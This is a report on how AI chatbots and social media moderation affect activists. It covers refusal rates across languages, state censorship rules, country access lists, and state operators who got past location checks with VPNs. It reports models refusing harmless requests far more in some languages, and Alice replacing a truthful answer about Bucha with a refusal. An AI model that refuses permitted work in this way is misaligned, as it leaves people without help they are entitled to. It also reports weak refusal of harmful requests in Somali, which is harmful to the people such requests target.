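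In a small recent test, Yandex's Russian assistant, Alice, refused 86% of questions in English but endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian, the Kyiv Independent reported. The test had only seven questions, according to the European Leadership Network, so each figure presumably means six out of seven. A screen recording from the test shows Alice writing a truthful answer about the massacre in Bucha, then replacing it with a refusal a few seconds later. A separate filter probably blocked the answer after the model had written it.

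The clearest test of current models comes from Switzerland, where the government publishes information on each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine models the official texts for 48 referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German texts but only 54% of the short Romansh ones. It refused 13% of the full German texts, which include both sides' arguments. Mistral's model refused 42% of the short texts in Romansh, which only about 60,000 people speak regularly. Grok refused more when the texts were longer, especially in French.

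These rates don't measure over-refusal, because there are good reasons for a model not to vote, and Barmettler also counted long or ambiguous replies as refusals. But a model's answer should be the same in German and Romansh. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% and 94% of the referendums, respectively, while Mistral's model did so on only half. It voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh.

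### Refusing too much and protecting too little

In the same language, a model can refuse too many legitimate requests and too few harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to write a leaflet in Somali for a women's group's meeting, but write threatening messages for the group's opponents to send to its members. Both problems can be missed if all refusals are counted together.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in English, then sends translations in a language with little training data. The model refuses 95 harmful and 5 harmless requests in English, but 40 harmful and 20 harmless ones in the other language. It therefore refuses harmless requests four times as often in the other language and helps with harmful ones 12 times as often. The overall refusal rate falls from 50% to 30%, which doesn't show that people with harmless requests face more refusals.

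There is strong evidence that models, at least small open-weight ones, refuse too few harmful requests in some languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four such models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them in English but only 7% in Somali. Gemma-2-9B had the highest refusal rate in Somali, at 60%. The models may still have detected that the Somali requests were harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that, in languages with little training data, models' internal states differed between harmful and harmless requests even when the models answered both.

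Over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, follows no simple pattern across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three open models on harmless requests in many languages. A version of Llama refused 25.0% in Amharic and 22.0% in Basque, but 5.9% in Chinese and 4.8% in Dutch. Smaller languages did not always fare worse, since Olmo refused 6.5% in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech. A campaigner can't safely assume that the model that refuses least in one language will also refuse least in another.

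Models sometimes refuse more often in English than in other languages. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English prompts about demographic groups and none in Swahili, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). More than 60% of the refusals involved race or ethnicity. The model seems to have reacted to particular English words, perhaps because its safety training was mostly in English. Gemini refused none in either language.

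Other tests suggest that the subject matters as much as the language. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused eight of 400 medical questions in Zulu (2.0%) and six of 400 in Swahili (1.5%), while GPT-5.4 refused almost none in any of the nine languages. By contrast, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were asked to rewrite hateful text without the hate, political ideology drew the most mistaken refusals in every language tested. A Zulu-speaking campaigner therefore can't infer much from the low refusal rates on health questions about whether a model would help with a political leaflet.

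In *TukaBench* (2026), models refused many harmless prompts in both English and African languages, and gave more off-target replies in the African languages. A reply about the wrong subject helps a campaigner no more than a refusal does.

Developers can reduce refusals of harmless requests in languages with little training data. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, extra multilingual safety training cut Llama's rate of such refusals from 25.0% to zero in Amharic and from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque, which the researchers had left out of that training as a test. None of the tests in these languages used requests for petitions or strike notices, so the size of the problem for movements is still unknown.

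### How governments influence models

China has the most explicit rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism, or that undermines social stability. Services that can influence public opinion or have "the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they launch. The rules treat mobilisation as a separate concern, much as the research on social media censorship would predict.

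Companies have to enforce this themselves, and the Cyberspace Administration of China checks on them. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the regulator reported that companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

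Rules like these probably affect the models, but it is hard to prove by how much. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's test, came out before the rules took effect, and the three later Chinese models refused three to six times as often. The rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it also came from a more academic background than its rivals.

Training data may instead explain why Chinese models refuse more often. Decades of censorship have removed much discussion of protest from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what remains may avoid the subject without any instruction from its developer. Pan and Xu tried to separate these two explanations by asking models the same questions in English and Chinese. Models refused more in Chinese, as expected if training data matters, but the difference between languages was much smaller than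 the difference between Chinese and American models. They conclude that training data can't be the whole explanation. The test isn't decisive, because a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that changing the country in a request changes the answer, but not whether the cause was a regulator, the training data or general safety training. The American models also refused more about China, although they aren't subject to the Chinese regulator, so a higher refusal rate about China doesn't by itself show that the regulator caused it.

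Elsewhere, governments have mostly objected to particular answers. In February 2024 Gemini answered a question about whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and an Indian minister said the answer broke the law. The following month the Indian government told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models, but it dropped the requirement about two weeks later. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Incidents like these give companies a reason to make their models avoid discussing a leader at all, which would also affect people with fair criticisms.

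But a company may restrict political answers for its own reasons. Google announced limits on election questions in December 2023, three months before the government's order, though it began limiting Gemini's answers about elections in India in the same month as the order. Haman and Školník, whose work Barmettler cites, found that Gemini refused 79% of the time during the 2024 European elections. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on nearly all the short German texts, which suggests that Google's caution outlasted that election year, although a model that refuses to vote may still provide information.

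A July 2025 US executive order against "woke AI" tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else, but keeping two versions costs money, so a company that wants federal contracts may also change its public model. The change might help causes that the model used to treat worse than their opponents, or it might produce blander answers for everyone. Auditors could find out by running the same matched pairs on the company's models from before and after the change.

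National versions of a chatbot would allow an even better test. In May 2025, OpenAI launched a programme that offers governments a ChatGPT adapted to their country's language and culture. The adaptation might only improve the grammar and add local examples, or it might also change what the model says about the government. A tester could ask the national and standard versions for the same two leaflets, one against a policy of the partner government and one against a similar policy elsewhere. If the standard version wrote the first leaflet and the national version repeatedly refused, the training data and the company's general caution would be unlikely explanations, because both versions would share them.

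## Who cannot get access at all?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of supported countries, and all three leave out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba. An organiser in Minsk therefore has no permitted way to use their models, even for a harmless flyer. State-backed operators in some of these countries have gained access anyway, and the companies' own reports suggest that location limits block individual dissidents more easily than government ministries.

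### Three lists with different gaps

The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for developers who use its Gemini models, as they stood in spring and summer 2026.

| Place | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba | No | No | No |
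| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Myanmar, Afghanistan | Yes | No | No |
| Nicaragua, Ethiopia, Eritrea, Sudan, Libya, Mali, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Vietnam, Turkmenistan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The companies' country lists don't closely follow how repressive a government is. A Saudi dissident can use all three companies' models, while a Nicaraguan one can use ChatGPT but not Claude. Google's models may be available in more countries than its list shows. Google tells developers in unlisted countries to try Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, and according to an older Google help page, the Gemini web app was available in more than 230 countries and territories.

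### Law, company policy and censorship

US law leaves the companies little choice about some of these places, because the United States has broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI's terms once barred use in embargoed countries and by anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list, according to EarldridgeJazzedPineda in *The service is only available in some countries approved by its government*, an entry on a website that reviews terms of service. A reviewer there couldn't find the wording in March 2026.

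Sanctions can't explain every gap, though. The United States has no general embargo on China. It ended its main sanctions programme on Syria in mid-2025, yet Syria was still missing from all three lists a year later. Even the embargo on Iran has exceptions. During the 2022 protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the US Treasury allowed companies to offer Iranians a wider range of communication tools, including some cloud services. It is unclear whether a chatbot would qualify, and a company that guesses wrong risks a large penalty.

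Anthropic has gone further than the law seems to require. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from unsupported regions through their ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* calls this the first such policy from a major US AI company. Anthropic argues that companies under authoritarian control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff want. It also worries that these companies will use Claude's answers to train rival models.

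These are reasonable concerns about a large technology company, but the rule has no exception for the government's opponents. Suppose a Hong Kong newspaper's journalists flee to Taipei, while a Hong Kong company still owns the paper. Taiwan is on Anthropic's list, but the newspaper can't use Claude until its ownership changes.

Some governments also block these services. China does, so even if Anthropic and OpenAI dropped their own limits, a dissident in Chengdu would need a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Turkmenistan is on all three lists, but its government blocks much of the internet, so being on a list doesn't guarantee that people can connect.

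### A dissident, an exile group and a ministry

Suppose a dissident in Minsk wants Claude's help with an appeal for political prisoners. According to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, she must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one. A VPN can disguise where she is, but she still needs the foreign number. For a paid plan, she also needs a card from one of Anthropic's supported billing locations, which are listed separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* similarly warns that the company will block people who use payment methods from unsupported countries.

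If she gets around these barriers, she is still breaking the company's rules, and it can close her account at any time. Appealing on the basis that her request was harmless would probably not help, because the rule she broke concerns her location.

An exile group in Vilnius has a much easier time, because with Lithuanian phone numbers and a Lithuanian bank card it can use both companies' models as any local charity would. Sharing that access is harder, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* apply the regional limits to a customer's users as well as to the customer. The group may therefore use Claude to write a guide for prisoners' families and send it to Minsk, but it may not run a Claude-based chatbot that answers those families' questions. OpenAI also prohibits offering access from unsupported countries.

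A member of the group who goes home to an unsupported country to visit a sick parent may also be unable to log in to ChatGPT there. OpenAI warns that the error can persist after the traveller returns to a supported country, and suggests clearing the browser's cache and cookies or using another browser.

The third user works for a ministry and has a budget, colleagues abroad and several accounts. Suppose the provider finds and closes 20% of accounts from unsupported countries each month. The dissident, who has one account, has a 26% chance of still having it after six months. A ministry user with ten accounts loses about two a month and replaces them. If the closures were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same month would be about one in ten million, but the real risk is higher because a provider that finds one account in a network often finds the others. Even then, the ministry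 can buy new phone numbers and start again, while the dissident may have borrowed the only foreign number she could get.

### State operators got in

The third user resembles real cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three accounts run by people working in or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They repeatedly named their employers, roles and locations in conversations with Claude, which helped Anthropic identify them. The sign-up checks had not stopped them, and a more discreet operator might have kept access for longer.

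Some state bodies used Claude against people whom the location limits keep out. Anthropic found an Iranian unit that had analysed hundreds of thousands of social media posts and picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write an internal manual on AI in surveillance. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts in both cases, but only after some of the work was done.

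Anthropic also removed four accounts that produced material for Russian state media. One belonged to an employee of a state-owned outlet who used Claude for on-screen captions and voiceover scripts. Another belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. Anthropic doesn't say where these people were. Some may have been in supported countries, where a limit based on physical location would not have stopped them.

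OpenAI has had similar problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that operators had used VPNs to get round its ban on access from Russia, then asked ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. Another Russian operation, exposed by OpenAI in October, also relied on VPNs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed it in Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence operations spread, the highest rating it had given to one it disrupted. Bans don't always last either. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned to its models a year after OpenAI exposed it and also tried other companies' AI tools.

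These reports cover only operators who got access and were later caught, so they can't show how many others gave up at the phone check or still have access. Location limits may well deter small or careless operators. But the companies could have banned nearly all the operators in these reports for deception or surveillance without a location rule, so the main benefit of the limits has to come from deterring people, and nobody has counted how many they deter.

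Nobody seems to have counted the activists who lack access either. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, so the limits don't stop everyone without state backing. Activists from Iran, Russia, Belarus and China don't seem to have published detailed descriptions of losing or lacking access. This is only weak evidence that few have been affected, because anyone who describes using a VPN may lose their account and attract police attention.

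### When a government calls a movement terrorist

Governments can also put a movement at risk of losing access by listing it as terrorist or extremist. A Russian court declared Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation extremist in 2021. In July 2025 the United Kingdom banned the protest group Palestine Action under its terrorism laws, and the group's co-founder challenged the ban in court. A company that followed every government's list would help some governments silence their critics, but it might break the law if it ignored them all.

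OpenAI and Anthropic don't name any list of banned groups in their usage policies. OpenAI prohibits use for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". Anthropic's rule is broader and also prohibits "material support" for organisations or individuals "associated with" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. A movement therefore can't look up whether it is banned, or tell how loose an association would count under Anthropic's rule.

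"Material support" is also a term in US criminal law, where it covers much more than money and weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld applying the law to people who wanted to teach listed groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. Anthropic's policy doesn't define the term, but if it has the same meaning there, a mediator who asks Claude to prepare a negotiation course for a listed group is breaking the policy.

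Government lists of banned groups can also apply through a more general clause in Anthropic's policy, which prohibits violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". While Britain bans a group, a Londoner who uses Claude to write a leaflet inviting support for it is probably breaking British law, and therefore Anthropic's policy. Someone in Dublin who uses Claude to write the same leaflet probably isn't breaking the policy, unless Anthropic itself considers the group extremist.

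The clause is harder to defend in authoritarian countries. In 2014, Saudi Arabia's interior ministry classed calls for atheism as terrorism. Read literally, Anthropic's clause would make a regulation like that part of the company's own rules for Saudi users. Those users have only the wording to go by, though Anthropic may not intend to enforce it this way, and the same policy bars governments from using Claude to choose content to censor.

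There seems to be no documented case of OpenAI or Anthropic closing an account because a government had listed a movement. In one recent case, Anthropic banned an operator whose work matched the priorities of Chinese state security. The operator had used Claude to track and try to recruit people with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. China designates those units as terrorist, but Anthropic didn't have to decide whether their members could use Claude.

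An exile opposition movement lost accounts over an influence operation. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and found that at least four of those involved worked for media outlets of its political front. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. They also collected data from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, including by arrest history. The impersonation alone would justify a ban, whatever the movement's cause. The United States listed the MEK as a terrorist organisation until 2012, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the listing played any part in the bans.

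### Resellers and government customers

People who can't open an account sometimes use an intermediary that has one. Since November 20, services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval. The rule covers model routers and gateways, which pass users' requests to AI models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse.

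An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval, so a union can build a picket rota planner without asking OpenAI. A federation that runs a shared gateway for 60 member groups, some without a bank card, probably does have to ask, and the policy sets no deadline for a decision. Anthropic also prohibits unauthorised resale and proxying. These rules close a route that state operators could use, but it may also be the only route open to a group that fails the phone and payment checks. OpenAI's rule is too new for anyone to have measured either effect.

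Governments have a more formal route to access, through OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions and Anthropic's tailored contracts. OpenAI requires approval for national security, policing and intelligence work. When deciding whether to grant it, OpenAI considers the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and its principles also restrict mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's policy doesn't limit exceptions to governments, so an exiled newsroom could in theory request one, but its only example is security and police work.

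Anthropic's contracts are only for governments. Other users can apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but the policy mentions no similar programme for human rights groups.

### Can an open-weight model replace a closed account?

A group that can't get an account can use an open-weight model without a phone check, a payment check or the risk of a ban. How useful the model is depends largely on the group's computers. A model's size in gigabytes is roughly its number of parameters (the values it learned in training) in billions, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The smaller of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has about 21 billion parameters and takes up about 13 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Downloading it at 5 megabits per second takes nearly six hours.

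A volunteer who is comfortable installing software can usually set up a model of that size in an evening. The largest models are much harder to run. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when each parameter is stored in half a byte. A server with that much memory costs far more than most small groups can afford. They could rent one abroad, but they would again need an account and a working bank card.

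The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and those that can run on a laptop are further behind. The difference may hardly matter for a short leaflet in Russian, but it is likely to matter more for a long legal document or for a language with little training data, such as Uyghur.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so Chinese dissidents in particular would find them a poor substitute. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused most political requests set in China, and running a model on one's own computer doesn't remove refusals it learned in training. A Belarusian group may have less trouble with these models, though the experiment didn't include Belarus.

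Developers can retrain a model to remove such refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Anyone can download it, but with 671 billion parameters it is far too large to run on a laptop. A small group could retrain a smaller model if it has a few hundred good examples and a member with the skill.

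When a group runs a model on a laptop, no company holds a record of what the group asked, but police who seize the computer may find the drafts on it. People without a suitable computer are more likely to turn to a chatbot that their own government allows. For a Russian activist that could mean Yandex's Alice, whose operator has to obey Russian law if the authorities ask for the activist's data.

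## What does the moderation of activists on social media predict?

Social media companies have moderated political content for much longer than AI providers have, and researchers have studied the results. Wrongful removals have done the most harm where filters work poorly in a language or where a movement's politics involve groups on a terrorist list. Charities and issue groups have also struggled with rules on political advertising, because it is often unclear whether the rules cover them. Several of the conditions behind these mistakes also apply to AI providers, but a person whose request is refused usually has more alternatives than one whose post is deleted.

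### Who loses posts, and for what?

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 Americans whether a platform had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content and 19% had lost an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, the figures were 34% and 21%, compared with 25% and 10% among moderates. Black participants were more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% compared with 10%), but the difference for content was not statistically significant.

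A second survey asked 207 people from these three groups what content they had lost. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 described posts that the researchers classed as clearly false, often about Covid-19. Only two of the 66 transgender participants did. But 14 transgender participants had lost material that the platform labelled "adult" even though it seemed to follow the rules, compared with two conservatives. One transgender participant had shared an educational blog about gender surgery on Facebook, which allows nudity in that context. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with one conservative.

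Conservatives and transgender people both had more removals than their comparison groups, apparently for different reasons. Many of the conservatives had broken the rules, while many of the transgender participants had been moderated by mistake. Counting removals alone would not have revealed this difference, just as counting refusals can't distinguish sensible caution from over-refusal.

The researchers judged the posts from participants' descriptions, without seeing the posts themselves. They disclosed that they were all politically liberal, which could have affected how they judged conservatives' posts. The survey asked only about removals that participants disagreed with, so a group quicker to object would report more removals.

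Other research supports their explanation for conservatives, though. A research review in Tech Policy Press found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more because of their views. Haimson and colleagues cite a YouTube study in which Jiang and colleagues found heavier moderation of comments under right-leaning videos and traced the difference to more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship.

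An AI model may therefore refuse one movement more often because that movement breaks the rules more often, and anyone who finds such a gap has to rule this out before attributing it to bias. Even if rule-breaking explains the gap, the rules may still be unfair, because some prohibit things that one side of a conflict can avoid much more easily than the other.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

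In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta, which owns both, later hired the consultancy BSR to examine whether its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content was biased. BSR's report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts* (2022), draws on access to internal data and staff that outside researchers rarely get.

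BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers. Meta's systems also flagged Arabic posts much more often before anyone had reported them, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta also left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Palestinians therefore lost more legitimate posts and had less protection from incitement in Hebrew.

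BSR suggested that Meta may have made more mistakes with posts in Palestinian Arabic because it sent them to reviewers who didn't know the dialect well. Meta trained its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so they probably learned the reviewers' mistakes too. On the busiest days, Meta had up to ten times the usual number of cases and too few reviewers for either Arabic or Hebrew.

BSR found no sign that Meta had meant to treat anyone worse. BSR also had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. Without that data, even a comparison of mistakes is hard to interpret, because a filter that is equally accurate in both languages can make more mistakes in the one whose speakers post more about armed groups.

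Separate evidence suggests that the mistakes were common. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*, more than 100 native Arabic speakers reviewed 448 posts about the conflict that Facebook had deleted. Their reviews suggested that over half should have stayed up. The posts were all in Arabic, so the study can't show whether Hebrew speakers fared better.

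The figures that Human Rights Watch (2023) published after the next war began are more lopsided. Of 1,050 cases of wrongful suppression on Facebook and Instagram, 1,049 involved support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. This count doesn't measure how often each side lost posts, because the cases came from a public appeal in English, Arabic and Hebrew. Human Rights Watch received 1,285 reports by late November and left out those it couldn't substantiate. Supporters of Palestine may have been much more likely to see or answer the appeal, and Human Rights Watch warns that the cases may not reflect the overall distribution.

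The cases are better evidence of how moderation goes wrong. Meta removed comments such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam and applied its rules on dangerous organisations to neutral mentions of Hamas. More than 300 people showed they had been unable to appeal. A later collection has similar strengths and limits. Novara Media's *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* describes 3,520 complaints that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh received between 2021 and 2025. In most of them, Meta hadn't told the user which rule they had supposedly broken.

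### Did Meta's looser rules change the pattern?

In January 2025 Meta loosened its moderation. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reported that Meta would allow some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people that it used to remove. Meta would also use its automated systems to look for severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and review lesser ones only when users reported them.

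Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes even if its judgement hasn't improved. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals had fallen by as much as 50%, and the digital rights group SMEX argued that the figures improved partly because Meta was searching less actively for violations.

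Meta has since begun to publish a worldwide accuracy rate. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) found that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) found that by mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. These headline figures aren't split by language or cause, so they don't show whether the mistakes are evenly spread. If one removal in 1,000 concerned a particular movement, and Meta got half of those wrong instead of 9%, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.04 percentage points.

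Meanwhile, some movements reported more account removals and restrictions. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks the suppression of posts about gender and health, counted 210 removed or severely restricted accounts in 2025, up from 81 in 2024, according to Cosmopolitan Philippines (2025). Many of the cases came in a wave that began in October and affected more than 50 organisations, most of them working on abortion, reproductive health or queer rights (reports summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations' accounts*). Meta denied enforcing its rules according to a group's identity or advocacy.

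Repro Uncensored's count may have risen partly because more people knew where to complain. A software bug may also have contributed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, but did not identify whose posts it affected.

But some of the complaints concern posts that Meta's written rules allow. Buckley (2025), who reviewed nearly 100 submissions about abortion-related removals for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), found that Meta's enforcement did not match those rules. Meta's new priorities may help explain why this mismatch persisted after the company loosened its moderation, because posts about abortion pills mention prescription drugs, and drugs are among the subjects that Meta still polices automatically. EFF's *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*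 (August 2026) reported that merely discussing prescription medication could still trigger removals.

Something similar could happen with AI. A provider can drop its ban on advocacy, as Anthropic did, without helping a movement whose requests resemble a more serious violation. For example, a safeguard filter might misclassify a leaflet about abortion pills as an advert for illegal drugs and block it, even though the usage policy allows leaflets.

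Looser moderation also had downsides for people in politics. Removals of hateful content fell by 79%, according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers on Facebook tripled. Activists may now have fewer posts removed by mistake but receive more threats.

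### Bans on political advertising

The closest precedent for OpenAI's ban on campaigning is a ban on political advertising, because both restrict honest political work as well as deception. Twitter banned political ads in November 2019. Its first plan also covered issue ads, and critics pointed out that an oil company could still advertise while a climate group could not buy ads to respond. Twitter then allowed ads for causes, with limits on targeting. It reversed the ban in 2023, under Elon Musk.

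By October 2025, Meta and Google had both stopped running political ads in the European Union, where a new law imposed detailed transparency requirements. Meta's withdrawal also covered ads about social issues. A housing charity there can still post that rents are too high, but it can't pay Meta to show the post to people who don't follow it.

A ban on political ads could favour incumbents and large parties, because they already have followers and press coverage, while a new party has to pay to reach strangers. But large parties also spend more on ads, so a ban removes one of their advantages. There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger, and the EU withdrawals are recent.

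The best evidence on how such rules work in practice comes from *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022). It covers 33.8 million ads collected from 215,030 Facebook pages between July 2020 and February 2021. Every page had run at least one ad that Facebook treated as political. Half of the pages ran fewer than six ads in that period, while the busiest fifth ran about 82% of the political ads. A ban on political ads would therefore affect many small advertisers, even though most of the ads it stopped would come from large ones.

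During the study period, Facebook paused political ads in the US after the November 2020 election. But 1,018 pages that had previously declared all their ads as political ran 71,426 undeclared ads after the election. The researchers didn't check each ad, but considered them very likely to be political. One US senator, who had spent almost $10 million on ads, also ran undeclared ones without Facebook noticing. Advertisers who obeyed the pause lost paid reach that others kept. Campaigns that follow OpenAI's rules may similarly lose out to campaigns that don't.

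Facebook also took down ads that weren't political. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had removed as undeclared political ads. They judged 55% to be non-political and 22% political, and couldn't agree on the rest. Most of these mistakes didn't affect activists. Of the 166 non-political ads, 73 were for ordinary products or services and 42 were about Covid-19 or other health topics.

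However, charities and other issue groups had a higher rate of takedowns than parties and politicians. Based on the study's totals, issue groups had about 6.5 takedowns per 1,000 ads and political pages had 2.3. Some of the issue groups' takedowns were presumably correct, because the groups may not have realised that an ad counted as political. That mistake is easier to make when only some of a group's work is political. About 81% of political pages ran only political ads, so they could declare everything, but only 22% of issue groups could do the same.

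A refugee charity that asks for blankets one week and a change in asylum law the next might have to classify each ad separately. It would face a similar task under OpenAI's rules on campaigning and lobbying. A political party knows that its mass messages are campaign messages, but the charity has to work out when its public education becomes advocacy on a ballot measure or an attempt to sway legislators. The record on social media ads suggests that groups like this will make more mistakes than parties, and that OpenAI will make more mistakes about them.

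The comparison is weaker on money, because a party gets more reach for every extra euro it spends on advertising, while a basic chatbot subscription costs the same for a party of 50 members as for one of 50,000. A ban on AI campaigning therefore removes a tool that nearly every campaign can afford, unlike advertising, which rich campaigns can buy much more of. Campaigns with long contact lists would still get more use out of AI.

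### Which of these problems do AI providers share?

AI providers share the language problem. Tests of current models have found large differences in refusals between languages, with no simple pattern. If a provider trains a safeguard filter on the decisions of reviewers who misread a dialect, the filter could repeat their mistakes, as BSR suspected had happened with Palestinian Arabic. Newer systems may be better at this. Meta reported that recent language models beat its existing automated systems and human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities, but that task doesn't require knowledge of Palestinian Arabic.

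Lists of banned organisations are a less certain parallel. According to Human Rights Watch, Meta's policy on dangerous organisations relies heavily on US terrorist lists, which include Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. In 2021 the policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government, so a Gaza resident who praised the Hamas government for repairing a road could break the rule, while an Israeli could praise their own government for the same work without breaking it. Civil society groups also told BSR that some violent Israeli groups were missing from Meta's list.

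OpenAI and Anthropic don't name any such list in their usage policies, but both companies are subject to the same US law as Meta. Careless use of a list can also cause mistakes. During the 2021 crisis, a worker at one of Meta's contractors copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. As a result, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

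OpenAI also uses blocklists, so it could make the same kind of mistake, and the mistake would probably take longer to discover. Users reported the missing hashtag on May 11, and Meta explained the error the next day. If a chatbot failed on requests that mentioned the mosque, each user would see only their own failed request and might assume it was a technical fault.

Mass reporting, in which opponents flood a platform with complaints about an activist, should matter much less for AI. Opponents can't report private conversations, although they could report a public chatbot that a movement had built. Even on social media, only three of the 207 people in the second survey by Haimson and colleagues described a mass-reporting campaign against them. That may be an undercount, because users often can't tell who reported them. Meta's decision to review less serious violations only after someone reports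 them may also have given organised complainers more influence.

Governments, too, find it easier to target posts than private requests to an AI. Human Rights Watch cites media reports that Israel's Cyber Unit sent platforms 9,500 removal requests in the first weeks after October 7, 2023, about 60% of them to Meta. An Israeli official said the platforms complied 94% of the time. Some of these requests may have concerned real incitement, but outsiders can't check. Governments can also rely on local law, which led Meta to restrict more than 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025.

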